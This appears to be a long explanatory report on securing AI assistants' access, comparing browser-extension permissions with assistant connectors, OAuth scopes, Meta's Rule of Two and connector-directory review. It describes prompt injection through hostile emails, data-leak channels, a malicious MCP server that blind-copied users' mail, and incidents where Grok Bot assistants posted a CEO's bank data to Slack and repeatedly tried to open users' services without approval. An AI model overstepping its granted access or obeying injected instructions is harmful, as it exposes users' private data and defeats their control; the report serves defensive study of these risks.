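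In an AI assistant, the application runs commands it receives from a model, which is roughly what Google's rule against interpreters forbids in extensions. Extensions can also work this way. To show what an attacker could do, Perrotta and Hao built test extensions that periodically contacted a server, collected commands and ran them in the user's browser. Google can ban the technique because most legitimate extensions work without it, but an assistant needs to act on newly generated commands to do its job.

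This also limits how much users can help each other. In Felt and colleagues' study, the minority of users who paid attention to permissions could warn others about an app because everyone who installed it had the same code. An assistant's behavior also depends on what it reads, so a thousand people can use it safely and the next can still receive a message that misdirects it.

### Access needs that emerge during a task

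As in the GitLab example, an assistant's needs often become clear only during the task. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, therefore consider permissions granted at installation a poor fit. An assistant booking a flight might need the user's name, date of birth and payment card. A faulty or malicious booking tool might also request a passport number, which a domestic flight may not require. A list of data that the user approved months earlier is unlikely to distinguish between domestic and international flights.

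Chrome partly handles the case where a developer doesn't know which sites an extension will need. The developer can declare all secure websites as optional and then have the extension request them one at a time. An assistant could do the same, but each request needs a click, and people use assistants so that they don't have to supervise each step. Wu and colleagues expect frequent prompts to tire users, a problem that phones and browsers also have.

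Clicking an extension also shows what the user wants more clearly than invoking an assistant does. Someone who clicks the web clipper wants to save the page in front of them, so the click identifies both the purpose and the page for `activeTab`. Someone who asks an assistant to "sort out the invoices" hasn't named the messages or sites involved, and may not know which ones the assistant will need.

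Outsiders also have a harder time judging whether an assistant has too much access than whether an extension does. Jana and colleagues group extensions that do the same job and look for any that request unusual permissions. They tested this on 44,000 Chrome extensions, and Google used their methods in its store. The approach works best for software with a narrow purpose, which Google's store rules encourage. The store would reject an extension that both converted images and compiled bibliographies. A general assistant might do both, so it has no typical set of permissions to compare it with. A connector for a single service would be easier to judge.

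### Hostile text

Suppose the stranger's message reaches the invoice extension instead of the assistant. The extension finds no attachment labelled "invoice" and does nothing. If the stranger attached a fake invoice, the extension would file it, but no wording would make it search for the contract, because its code has no such step. For the same reason, the extension can't summarise the mail, and it would miss a real invoice that the supplier had labelled "statement".

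Hostile web pages can nevertheless exploit some extensions. In *EmPoWeb*, Somé (2019) studied the messages that pages can send to extensions. His program flagged about 4,000 of 78,315 Chrome, Firefox and Opera extensions as suspicious, and he checked their code by hand and found 197 that a web page could exploit. Some would fetch any web address that a page sent them and return the contents. Browsers normally stop one site from reading a user's data on another, but these extensions had permission to read both, so a hostile page could get the data through them, which is the same misuse of authority as in Hardy's compiler.

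Somé's results rule out the simple claim that extensions treat content as data and assistants treat it as instructions. But the 197 extensions are only 0.25% of those he examined. His program may have missed others, and he looked at just one way for pages to influence extensions. More importantly, each of the 197 had a specific flaw that someone could find in the code and a developer could repair, for example by limiting which addresses the extension will fetch. By the time Somé published, Firefox had removed all the extensions he reported, and Opera had removed all but two.

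If an extension fetches any address it is sent, a developer can restrict the addresses, and a reviewer can confirm by reading the code that the restriction applies to every message. An AI assistant has no equivalent flaw to repair, because it follows a stranger's instructions using the same ability that lets it understand an oddly labelled invoice. Training may make it follow such instructions less often, but can't provide the assurance that reading the extension's code does. This difference in kind makes the other differences more serious, because a stranger can exploit whatever flexibility the assistant has.

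### Permission by site

Chrome's permissions handle combinations of sites badly even for extensions. If a user gives the invoice extension access to the webmail and document sites, the manifest cannot specify that the extension may save invoices to the document site but may not put documents in outgoing mail. The installation warning covers access to each site but not the movement of data between them.

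The list of sites provides some protection. Google says an extension can send its own network requests only to domains in its permissions, so the invoice extension couldn't use them to fetch data from an attacker's server. But Rana and Nagda note that scripts can make requests in many other ways, including by adding an image to a page, as EchoLeak did. The extension could also email the contract to anyone through the webmail site, which is on the list.

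Extensions and assistants share this weakness, but it matters less for the invoice extension because reviewers can trace where its code sends each piece of data. Users connect several services to an assistant so that it can combine them in ways nobody specified, and a list of approved sites doesn't distinguish a combination the user wanted from one a stranger requested.

### Who can change what the program does

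An extension and an AI assistant can both change after the user approves them without triggering a new prompt. An extension might update every few weeks, whereas new text reaches an inbox all day, but that is only a difference of degree. The more important difference is that Chrome can check permissions again with each new version. A new email offers no comparable moment unless the application checks every message or every action.

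Browser extensions and AI assistants differ fundamentally in who can change what they do. The Trust Wallet attacker needed a stolen key and had to get past Google's review, and Trust Wallet could then replace the malicious version for everyone. To redirect the inbox assistant, an attacker needs only the user's email address, and removing the malicious email from one inbox doesn't protect anyone else.

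A fixed limit can still be useful when nobody can predict the program's behaviour. Google describes extension permissions partly as a way to limit the damage if an attacker compromises the extension. Limiting damage this way doesn't depend on reading the code, so permissions can serve the same purpose for assistants. Wu and colleagues think permissions at installation could still suit one part of an assistant, the OAuth grants that connect it to the user's accounts.

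## What can be decided when a connector is installed?

Chrome's permissions limit an extension even when nobody can predict what it will do. For an AI assistant, the closest equivalent is the access people grant when they install a connector. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 assistants in production and found that 16 let people configure the scope of access, 15 offered approval of actions at runtime, and 14 offered written policies.

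### From "connect" to a working token

Suppose the user in the inbox example works for a company that uses ChatGPT. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes how the company's mailbox would be connected:

1. An administrator enables the mail app for the company's workspace, and can limit it to certain groups of employees.
2. The user chooses to connect the app, signs in on the mail provider's own page and sees the scopes that ChatGPT is requesting.
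3. If the user agrees, the provider issues the tokens to OpenAI, which encrypts and stores the refresh token.
4. When the model calls a mail tool, OpenAI's code uses the refresh token to get a short-lived access token, holds it in memory for that call and discards it almost immediately.

The model never receives either token, so a hostile message can't persuade it to reveal them. This doesn't stop the stranger in the inbox example, who only needs the model to ask OpenAI's code to use the token.

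Some companies skip the second step. For certain apps that copy documents into a search index, an administrator can sign in once with privileged credentials and connect the app for the whole workspace. Employees then see no consent screen, though ChatGPT should show each of them only what they could already open.

The mail provider has an allow-list too. Carl Heaton, a technology consultant, explains in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (2026) that Microsoft 365 by default lets employees give an app access to their own mailboxes. An administrator can forbid this, or allow it only for apps that come from verified publishers and request low-risk permissions. In Google Workspace, an administrator can restrict Gmail and Drive to trusted apps, which also cuts off untrusted apps that employees have already connected.

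A company needs to set both lists. If it configures ChatGPT carefully but leaves Microsoft's default in place, an employee can connect a different assistant to the same mailbox with one click. OpenAI lets a company claim its email domain, which stops employees from connecting work accounts to a personal ChatGPT account, but this doesn't affect other vendors' assistants. Heaton also warns against blocking everything, because people may then forward work email to a personal account.

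The consent screen is the user's main chance to object. Phone users in Felt and colleagues' study mostly ignored permission lists and misunderstood them. *OAuthHub* (2026), which proposes a local data hub to give apps narrower access, reports better understanding of OAuth requests. In its online survey about three apps, 91% to 97% of participants understood that the usual permission would give the app full access to their data. More than 40% leaned towards refusing it, and participants were less likely to refuse the narrower version.

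The survey results suggest that some users would choose narrower access if the screen offered it, although people answering a survey about permissions probably think more carefully about them than people who want their assistant to start working. The screen can offer narrower access only if the provider has defined scopes for it.

### What mail scopes can separate

Gmail and Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365, divide access to a mailbox in slightly different ways:

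| What the user wants to allow | Gmail scope | Microsoft Graph permission |
|---|---|---|
| See senders and dates, but not the text of messages | `gmail.metadata` | `Mail.ReadBasic` |
| Read messages | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Send messages without reading any | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` |
| Label or move messages, but not send any | None | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
| Prepare drafts, but not send them | None | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
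| Read only one sender, one folder or one week | None | None |

Gmail and Microsoft both have separate permissions for reading and sending, so a connector could summarise the 40 messages without being able to send mail. If the user also wants each message labelled "filed", a Gmail connector needs `gmail.modify`, which allows sending too. The Microsoft equivalent, `Mail.ReadWrite`, lets the connector delete mail but not send it.

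The last row shows the more serious gap. The user wants a summary of this morning's messages, but the narrowest scope that allows it covers the text of every message in the mailbox, including old contracts and password resets. Google Drive offers a narrower scope for files, which covers only those that the app created or that the user opened with it.

IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, traces the problem to OAuth's assumption that the user is present and approves a fixed set of scopes at the start. Even if scopes could be limited to a single folder or sender, the user would have to know at installation which folders or senders future requests will involve.

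### Limits above the scope

The assistant's vendor can give the model fewer actions than the token allows. In ChatGPT's business versions, an administrator can enable an app's read actions without its write actions, or choose actions individually. If the administrator turns off "send mail", the model can't use that action, even if the token permits sending.

The mail provider's server enforces a scope, so a read-only token can't be used to send mail, no matter who holds it. OpenAI's code enforces the switch, and a flaw in that code could expose the wider token behind it. A narrow scope is therefore safer where the provider offers one, and the switch is useful for distinctions the provider doesn't make.

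Apps also gain new actions over time. When an administrator enables all of an app's read actions, ChatGPT selects a setting that automatically enables future read actions, and there is a similar setting for write actions. These settings extend the approval to actions that nobody at the company has seen. An administrator can instead choose to keep new actions off until someone has reviewed them. In Chrome, by contrast, the browser itself may disable an extension when an update triggers a new warning.

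OpenAI's most precise control is the parameter constraint, a rule on the inputs to a tool. An administrator could allow "send mail" only for addresses in the company's domain, or let the model search only messages from approved senders. This makes one of the distinctions missing from the table above. Enforcement is also deterministic, so if the hostile message causes the model to try to email the contract to an outside address, the call fails.

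However, a constraint covers only the tool it applies to, so a rule on email recipients doesn't stop a web tool from sending the same data. OpenAI offers constraints to administrators at companies on its enterprise plan and recommends combining them with its other protections. Its whitepaper describes how the constraints should work but gives no figures on how many attacks they stop.

Administrators also have to find every place where settings apply. ChatGPT's controls on custom connectors don't directly apply to the command-line and editor versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. A company can add its own MCP server to ChatGPT, but OpenAI doesn't vet these servers and advises treating any data they receive as shared with an outsider.

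Individual users have fewer controls. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which lets the model operate a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions for the browser. A user might therefore set a mail connector to read-only, then sign in to webmail in that browser, where the connector's limits don't apply.

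### An assistant that can open whatever its user can

Connectors usually inherit the user's access. OpenAI says its apps enforce the source system's permissions, so ChatGPT can reach only what the user is already allowed to view. Slack says that Slackbot, the assistant in its workplace chat service, is similarly limited, and that it covers every public channel the user can access.

This prevents an assistant from giving a junior employee the chief executive's private files. But it assumes that people's existing access is about right, and in many organisations it isn't. Someone might share a salary spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake, and nobody might notice for years. An assistant can read material that its user has access to but doesn't read. In ITPro's *The AI-enabled Slackbot is now generally available*, Slack's chief marketing officer, Ryan Gavin, says he has access to hundreds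 of public channels that he isn't reading on most days, "but Slackbot is".

Gavin meant this as a selling point, and it is one, because people lose a lot of time looking for things their colleagues have already written. But the same search also makes the salary spreadsheet easy to find. An employee who asks an innocent question about pay could receive figures from it. The permission check would have worked correctly, because the employee was always allowed to open the file.

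Prompt injection makes this worse because a stranger who can't search the company's documents could get the assistant in the inbox example to do it. The assistant's search covers every overshared file as well as the contract. The user might not know that those files are accessible, so the consent screen gives little sense of how much they are exposing.

A connector can't correct sharing mistakes by itself, because it can't distinguish them from intentional sharing. An administrator can limit what some connectors index, for example by selecting particular sites or folders, or someone can fix the sharing settings at the source. Fixing the settings also protects the files from curious colleagues, but it is slow in an organisation with years of files.

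### The Rule of Two

Scopes and switches limit one service at a time. Harm often comes from a combination of services, as in Willison's three conditions for data theft. In October 2025, Meta published a design rule for such combinations, the "Agents Rule of Two". Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an assistant should have no more than two of these capabilities within one session:

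- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as deleting a message or saving a file, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. If a task needs all three capabilities, Meta says the assistant shouldn't act on its own and should at least have a person's approval or another reliable check.

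The inbox request needs all three. The assistant reads strangers' messages in a private mailbox, and saves invoices to a shared folder. Removing "send mail" is sensible but isn't enough to satisfy the rule, because saving a file also changes state. The user would have to give up more:

| Capability removed | How to remove it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Let the assistant read only mail from inside the company | Most of the invoices, which come from outside suppliers |
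| Private data | Give the assistant a separate mailbox for invoices and no access to other documents | The summary of the main inbox |
| Changes and outside communication | Use read-only connectors and show replies as plain text | Automatic filing |

Allowing mail only from approved suppliers would be a compromise on the first row. It would keep out the stranger in the example, but not an attacker who had taken over a supplier's account. The assistant would also miss the first invoice from any new supplier.

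The second row suits a company whose suppliers already write to a separate address for invoices. The hostile message could still disrupt the filing, but the assistant would have no contract to leak. For one person with one inbox, the third row is probably easiest, since filing a few invoices by hand takes less time than reading 40 messages.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and accepts that a design can follow it and still fail, for instance when a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule targets the worst outcomes of prompt injection, so an assistant with only two capabilities can still do harm. Heaton cites an example from Barracuda in which a phishing email contained hidden instructions for a summarising assistant to add a fake priority task of changing a supplier's bank details. A read-only assistant could still pass that task on to the user.

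Developers who split a task into sessions to satisfy the rule may still break it. For example, one session could read the mail and write a summary, and a second could use the summary to file documents. If the summary includes the stranger's words, the second session has untrustworthy input too.

### Failures without an attacker

Removing untrustworthy input leaves an assistant that can read private data and send it somewhere. The Rule of Two permits this combination, but it can still go wrong.

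Shane Mac, a startup chief executive, gave an assistant he named "Personal CFO" read-only access to his bank accounts. It ran on Grok Bot, a service from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, a Wall Street Journal report, says he kept a separate Grok Bot assistant for work, connected to his company's Slack. Around the start of October 2026, his account balances, house-building costs and subscriptions appeared in a company Slack channel. In posts quoted in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026), Mac said the message went out under his own name.

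According to Heaton, Mac had asked for a monthly report in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team", but the report appeared in a Slack channel called "Exec-team". No stranger was involved, and Mac later wrote that the assistant had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly".

Published accounts differ on how an assistant for personal finances could post to a work channel:

- Heaton writes that all of Mac's assistants shared the same connections.
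- Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reports that they shared one cloud computer.
- Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reports that the finance assistant had no access to Slack but could communicate with the one that did, which decided to post the report.

The last version fits with the ability of Grok Bot assistants to exchange context, which eWeek reports in *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer*.

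The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the assistants shared connections, connecting Slack for one connected it for all, and SpaceXAI could fix this by storing a separate grant for each assistant. If the assistants passed data to each other, separate grants wouldn't have helped, because each assistant stayed within its own access. Mac says the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

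On either account, Mac's setup didn't provide the separation he thought he had, even though two assistants with different names looked like two sets of permissions. Read-only access to the bank seems to have worked as intended, since nothing suggests the assistant moved any money. But read-only permission limits what an assistant can change at the source, and doesn't stop it from repeating what it has read. Many people would worry about transfers from a bank account and overlook the risk of disclosure.

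A later case involved the same product. Cybernews' *Told four times to stop, Grok tried to open Gmail and Slack* reports that two Grok Bot assistants tried 31 times over five days to use connected services, including Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar, without their owners' approval. One owner turned down the assistant's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon, and it tried again the next morning.

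The report comes from NewCore, a security company with an interest in promoting its gateway, which blocked all 31 requests. But NewCore says xAI (now SpaceXAI) confirmed the cause, a background feature that let the assistant check connected services without waiting for a message from the user. Administrators can now turn the feature off, but it remains on by default.

The owners had granted access by connecting the services, but a scope for reading mail doesn't require the assistant to wait for a request.

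### Taking access back

After the Slack incident, Mac disconnected his assistants from Google, his calendars, his bank and his payment services. With OAuth, a user can cancel each connection separately. OpenAI says it typically revokes and deletes stored credentials when a user or administrator turns an app off, the user's account is deleted, or the user loses access to the source.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) audited the privacy settings of AI products. In 18 of 30 products, it found controls over which connectors and third parties receive data. It found a control to revoke an assistant's access and clear its working state in only 11 of 28. Michael and Roesner found that commercial assistants let users change their permission settings over time, an option most academic proposals overlook.

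Users can usually revoke a mail connector's access in the mail provider's settings, even if the assistant has no button for this. But they have to know that this setting exists, and the mail provider can't delete what the assistant has already stored.

Data can remain in several places after the connection ends. OpenAI treats what an app retrieves like the rest of the chat and keeps it for as long as the company's retention settings allow. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* notes that ChatGPT may also save some connector data in its memory if the user has that feature on. Where ChatGPT keeps an indexed copy of a document store, it checks every hour for changed permissions, so a file could remain searchable in that copy for a short time after a colleague stops sharing it.

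Revocation becomes harder when one assistant hands work to another. Suppose the inbox assistant gives the invoices to a second assistant, which has its own token for the shared folder. If the user disconnects the mailbox, the second token still works. IETF's *Authorization revocation* (2026), another draft, says the standard OAuth procedure revokes tokens individually, which it identifies as a limitation for chains of assistants. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if a user withdraws consent partway through delegated work, the withdrawal may not reach every assistant.

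Revocation is therefore most useful for preventing future access. Someone who connects a mailbox to try out an assistant should disconnect it afterwards, but shouldn't assume that this restores everything to how it was.

### A cap on harm

Permissions set at installation are most reliable when they remove an ability entirely. If the connector's token covers only reading, the mail server will reject every attempt to send the contract, however persuasive the stranger's message is. This works even if neither the user nor the model notices the attack. The restriction applies only to that connector, though, so the user also has to consider the browser, the shared folder and anything else that could carry data out.

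An ability that the user wants to keep is harder to control. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the contract to an outside law firm. That request needs the same document and "send mail" tool as the stranger's attack. If the administrator has blocked outside recipients, both emails fail; otherwise, both can go through.

An administrator who had listed the law firm as an approved recipient could allow one and block the other. But someone has to add the firm before the user needs to send it anything, and the list doesn't stop the assistant from sending that firm another client's contract.

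## What can app-store review of connectors catch?

An administrator who limits "send mail" to approved recipients has to trust the connector to send each message only to the recipients named in the call. The connector's developer wrote the code that sends the mail, and most users cannot check it. Some assistant vendors therefore review connectors before listing them in directories that work much like app stores.

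In December 2025, OpenAI invited outside developers to submit apps with the announcement *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*. Its directory now lists plugins, which can contain a connection to an MCP server, skills, or both. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with supporting files, that a model reads to learn how to do a particular job.

### From upload to daily scans

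OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the process:

1. The developer verifies their identity, as an individual or a business. The directory shows this name to users.
2. The developer uploads the plugin, and OpenAI runs automated checks on its descriptions and skills.
3. The developer proves control of the MCP server's domain by publishing a code from OpenAI at a set web address.
4. OpenAI connects to the server and scans its tools.
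5. The developer supplies a test account, a video, five requests that the plugin should carry out and three that it should not.
6. OpenAI's review team tests the plugin and approves or rejects it. The developer can appeal.
7. The developer publishes the approved plugin, and from then on OpenAI scans the server daily.

For the inbox connector, a positive test might be "summarise my unread mail". OpenAI's examples of negative tests, written for a notes plugin, include a request to transfer $100. Tests written by the developer are more likely to reveal a broken connector than a dishonest one. A malicious server could also recognise the reviewer's test account and behave well only for that account.

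It is unclear how closely OpenAI's staff look at each plugin. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* says only that the company "may perform automated scans or manual reviews". The common reasons it lists for rejection are mostly practical, such as a login that doesn't work or a test that gives the wrong result, but one is that a plugin returns types of user data missing from its privacy policy.

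The rules also cover text that the model reads. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit descriptions that seek secrets, direct unauthorised data transfers or steer the model away from rival plugins. Each operation must be a separate tool, so a developer can't submit one general tool that performs whatever operation it is sent. Chrome's store similarly bans interpreters in extensions.

Anthropic, which runs a connector directory for its assistant Claude, rejects any tool that both reads and writes. This makes the settings from the previous section more useful, because when one tool does both, an administrator can't turn off writing without also turning off reading.

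After publication, OpenAI scans the server's tools and compares them with the versions it has approved. Suppose the developer of the inbox connector adds "forward mail", rewrites the description of "search mail" and deletes "archive mail". The next scan removes "archive mail" at once. "Forward mail" stays unavailable until it passes automated checks; an incomplete check doesn't count as a pass. If OpenAI holds back the change to "search mail", ChatGPT keeps using the approved description.

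These updates can go live after automated checks, without anyone at OpenAI reviewing them. Under the previous system, a developer had to submit a new version to change even one description, as jbrodriguez discovered in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*. The automated checks save developers a wait, but new tools get less scrutiny than the original ones did.

### Labels on tools

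OpenAI requires each tool to have three annotations, which are labels that the developer sets to true or false:

- `readOnlyHint` is true if the tool only retrieves or computes something and changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint` is true if the tool could delete or overwrite something, or do anything else that can't be undone, such as sending a message.
- `openWorldHint` is true if the tool can reach the public internet or arbitrary outsiders.

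A developer who applied these definitions to the inbox example might label the tools like this:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | True | False | False |
| Send mail | False | True | True |
| Save a new file in a private folder | False | False, if it can't overwrite anything | False |
| Search the public web | True | False | True |

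OpenAI states that annotations "do not grant permission". If a developer annotated "send mail" as read-only, the mail server would still reject the call unless the token covered sending. The annotation affects what the assistant's application does before it makes the call. Claude, for example, can run read-only tools without asking the user but always asks before running destructive ones, so a false annotation could let a tool run without the user's approval.

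OpenAI and Anthropic both look for faulty tool annotations during review. OpenAI lists annotations that don't match a tool's behaviour among its common reasons for rejection. Anthropic tells developers that missing annotations account for 30% of rejections. That figure suggests that review catches many incomplete submissions, but a missing annotation is an easy mistake to fix and isn't much evidence of malice.

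Even when accurate, none of the three annotations marks a tool as a source of untrusted content. For example, "Search mail" works within one private account, so its `openWorldHint` can be false even though it returns messages written by strangers.

Tool labels can also miss ways for data to leak. Miggo's attack on Gemini leaked private meeting summaries through a new calendar event. Under OpenAI's definitions, a developer could reasonably label a tool that creates private events as neither destructive nor open to the outside world.

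### Three other kinds of review

Anthropic groups connectors by how much it has reviewed them. It scans each submission automatically and, by default, lists those that pass as "Community" connectors. Some then receive a "Verified" review, in which a reviewer tests every tool. Users can also add a "Custom" connector that Anthropic hasn't reviewed.

Anthropic chooses which connectors to verify by how useful they seem to Claude users, not by how much damage they could do. A little-used connector with access to a mailbox would therefore get only the automatic scan unless Anthropic flagged it as useful. Favoring popular connectors makes some sense, since a flaw in one affects more people. Anthropic notes that verification "isn't a security audit", and that a Community connector has the same access as any other once the user connects it.

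Anthropic's (2026) directory policy, published in April, prohibits hidden instructions and attempts to extract Claude's memory or chat history. It also bars connectors and skills from directing Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere and follow them. A developer could put such instructions on a web page after the skill was approved, so the reviewer would not have checked them.

The MCP Registry is a public catalogue that describes MCP servers and where to find them, but doesn't hold their code. To list a server, a publisher must prove control of the GitHub account or domain in the server's name. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry leaves code scanning to the sites that host the code and to the directories that build on its list.

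The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol registry remove malware and spam, but they don't remove servers just for having security vulnerabilities. The project advises anyone who uses the list to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry is meant to supply other directories, which can apply stricter rules, so this policy is more reasonable than it would be for a store aimed at ordinary users.

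Google reviews apps that request access to its users' data, whichever assistant or directory they belong to. It classes some OAuth scopes as "sensitive" and others, which give wider access, as "restricted". According to Nango, a company that helps developers connect to other services, the scope for reading Gmail is restricted and the scope for sending mail through it is sensitive. An app that reads mail therefore gets a stricter review than one that can only send it.

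Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires a yearly assessment by an outside assessor approved by Google if restricted data passes through a company's servers. Exceptions include personal use and apps still in testing. According to Google's *Security Assessment*, the assessor checks that the app can handle data securely and delete it when a user asks. The requirements come from a published security standard, and an app that passes receives a "letter of validation".

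The four reviews compare as follows:

| Review | Check on the publisher | Check before approval | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's directory | Verified identity and proof of domain | Automated scans, test cases and a review team | Daily scan of tool definitions |
| Anthropic's directory | Company and contact details, but no technical proof of domain | Automated scan, plus a test of every tool for Verified connectors | Scans of plugin updates, but no resubmission when a connector's tools change |
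| MCP Registry | Proof of GitHub account or domain | None on the server's code | Removal after a problem comes to light |
| Google's restricted scopes | Check of the app's identity and domain | Review of how the app uses the data, usually with an outside security assessment | New assessment every year |

### What the reviewers approve and what runs

OpenAI keeps a copy of each tool's definition (its description, inputs and annotations) but not of the server's code. Every call goes to the developer's live server, so the developer can change the code or the answers it returns without a new review, as long as the tool still fits its approved definition.

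A day after approval, the inbox connector's developer could add code that copies every message to a private database. The tool would still be called "search mail", take the same inputs and return the right messages. Its definition would still match the approved copy when OpenAI ran its daily scan.

Chrome's reviewers can check more because they receive all of an extension's code. Skills are also submitted in full. OpenAI requires a new package whenever a skill changes, so its checks cover the text the model will read, but not any page that text tells the model to open.

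To freeze a connector's code, OpenAI would have to run the connector on its own servers. That would be expensive, and companies with large private systems might refuse to hand over their code. Developers who run their own servers can also fix a security flaw immediately instead of waiting for a reviewer.

Anthropic locks less of a connector after review than OpenAI does. According to Anthropic, the developer of a listed connector can add, change or remove tools by updating the server, without resubmitting the connector. The developer does need a reviewer's approval to change the tool names shown in the directory. Anthropic checks plugins more closely. It repeats its security scan on each new version and, if that version fails, keeps the old one listed.

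Anthropic promises "initial and ongoing reviews" in its policy but doesn't specify how often they happen. An earlier version of its *Manage your listing after publishing* stated that connectors were not re-reviewed on a schedule. The current version omits that statement, so users can't tell whether the practice has changed.

### A connector built to steal

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a connector for the email-sending service Postmark, was secretly copying its users' outgoing mail. Its developer had taken code from Postmark's official connector and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

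Koi found that the early versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled. When Koi contacted the developer, he didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new downloads but didn't remove the connector from computers that already had it.

Other sources support the central claim. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and said it had never published its MCP server on npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16 and sent email out by blind copy.

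The scale is much less certain. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, representing 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Koi admits that these are guesses. A download may also come from an automated system or from someone who never uses the package.

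Koi presents the case as a warning that a connector can work as expected for months and then become malicious. This one seems to have become malicious within days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, and puts total downloads at 1,643. People had less time to come to rely on the package, but a single check at upload would still have missed the theft.

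OpenAI's review might well have stopped this connector without finding the malicious line, because its guidelines reject impersonation and connectors that mainly give unofficial access to someone else's service. Requiring proof of identity might have deterred the developer less, since Koi says he used his real name and had an established public profile.

A developer who built a legitimate email service and then had its server add a blind copy to outgoing messages would be harder to catch. The model's call would contain only the intended recipient, because the server would add the blind copy after receiving the call. A rule limiting recipients to the company's domain would allow the call, and a user who checked it before approving it would see nothing wrong.

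Koi found the line because anyone could download the package and read its code. If the connector had run on a remote server, as OpenAI's directory normally requires, outsiders could not have read its code. They might still have noticed the extra address in email logs, but if the server had saved its own copies of the emails instead, the logs would not have shown it.

### A good connector that changes

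An honest developer can lose control of a connector. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists as malicious three versions of an MCP server from Postman, a software company unrelated to Postmark. The entry dates from late November 2025 and links to accounts of Shai-Hulud, the wider attack on software developers that also led to the Trust Wallet theft. As with Trust Wallet, checking the publisher's identity would not have helped, because the package was published under the real company's name.

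Review can catch some of these changes. If an attacker took over the inbox connector and added a tool called "export mailbox", or rewrote a description to make the model send data elsewhere, OpenAI would withhold the change until it passed the automated checks. But an attacker who controls the server can copy the messages that "search mail" already handles without adding a tool.

Google's annual assessment leaves a longer gap. An app that passes in January could run different code in March, perhaps ten months before its next assessment. Google's assessment is more useful against carelessness, because it examines how securely an app handles data. OpenAI's scan of tool definitions isn't designed to find weaknesses deep in a server's code.

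Such weaknesses may be common. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) cites an analysis by Equixly, another security company, which found command-injection flaws in 43% of the MCP servers it examined. A command-injection flaw lets an attacker disguise a command as ordinary input, so that the server's computer runs it. It is hard to say whether 43% is typical of the connectors people use without knowing how many servers Equixly examined or how it chose them. Most developers who leave such a flaw in their code probably mean no harm, so the figure does not show how many servers are malicious.

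### A good connector that delivers a hostile email

In the inbox example, nothing is wrong with the mail connector. Its developer is honest, its labels are accurate and its code matches its description. It returns all 40 messages, including the stranger's, because the user asked for them. The stranger may have written that message long after the review.

A reviewer could put a hostile message in the test account and see whether the assistant follows its instructions. This test would be worth running, particularly for connectors that fetch text written by outsiders. But a pass would show only that one version of the model resisted one message, and an attacker could try others. A failure would be hard to blame on the connector, since another assistant might handle the same message safely.

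Google's assessment has the same limit. A company could store mail securely, delete it on request and still run an assistant that emails a contract to a stranger. No review of outside developers could have prevented EchoLeak, because Copilot, the mailbox and the service that carried the data out all belonged to Microsoft.

Review can reduce the harm from a stranger's malicious message. OpenAI requires tools to return only data relevant to the request, so a search for invoices shouldn't put unrelated contracts into the model's input. This limits what the message can achieve, but doesn't stop it from reaching the model.

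### The benefits and costs of curation

The best argument for a curated directory is that individual users can't review connectors themselves. Few people could tell Postmark's connector from the copy on npm, and someone connecting a mailbox shouldn't have to read the connector's code. One competent review can protect everyone who installs a connector, and the platform can remove the listing if a problem emerges later.

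Review also gives honest developers a reason to limit what each tool can do and label it properly, because otherwise they can't get listed. This makes their connectors easier for administrators to restrict, which is probably a larger benefit than catching malicious developers, who can adapt to the checks.

Developers have to wait for review. In the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, one developer reported waiting about two weeks for approval of an update. This was before OpenAI introduced its automated route for tool changes. OpenAI still gives no estimate of how long a review will take. Google's process for restricted scopes can take several weeks.

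Review may also cost developers money. In May 2024, in *Casa verification*, D'Mello relayed Google's message that developers could no longer scan their own apps for the security assessment, and asked whether everyone would now have to pay. A large company can afford such a fee more easily than someone who builds a mail connector in their spare time, so strict review may leave users with fewer small suppliers.

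Review also gives the platforms power over developers who may compete with them. OpenAI wants plugins to do something its own products don't, which keeps the directory free of duplicates but also protects OpenAI's features. It can remove a plugin at any time, for any reason and without notice, and Anthropic reserves a similar right. Platforms do need to act quickly against malicious connectors. OpenAI lets developers appeal, but it hears the appeals itself.

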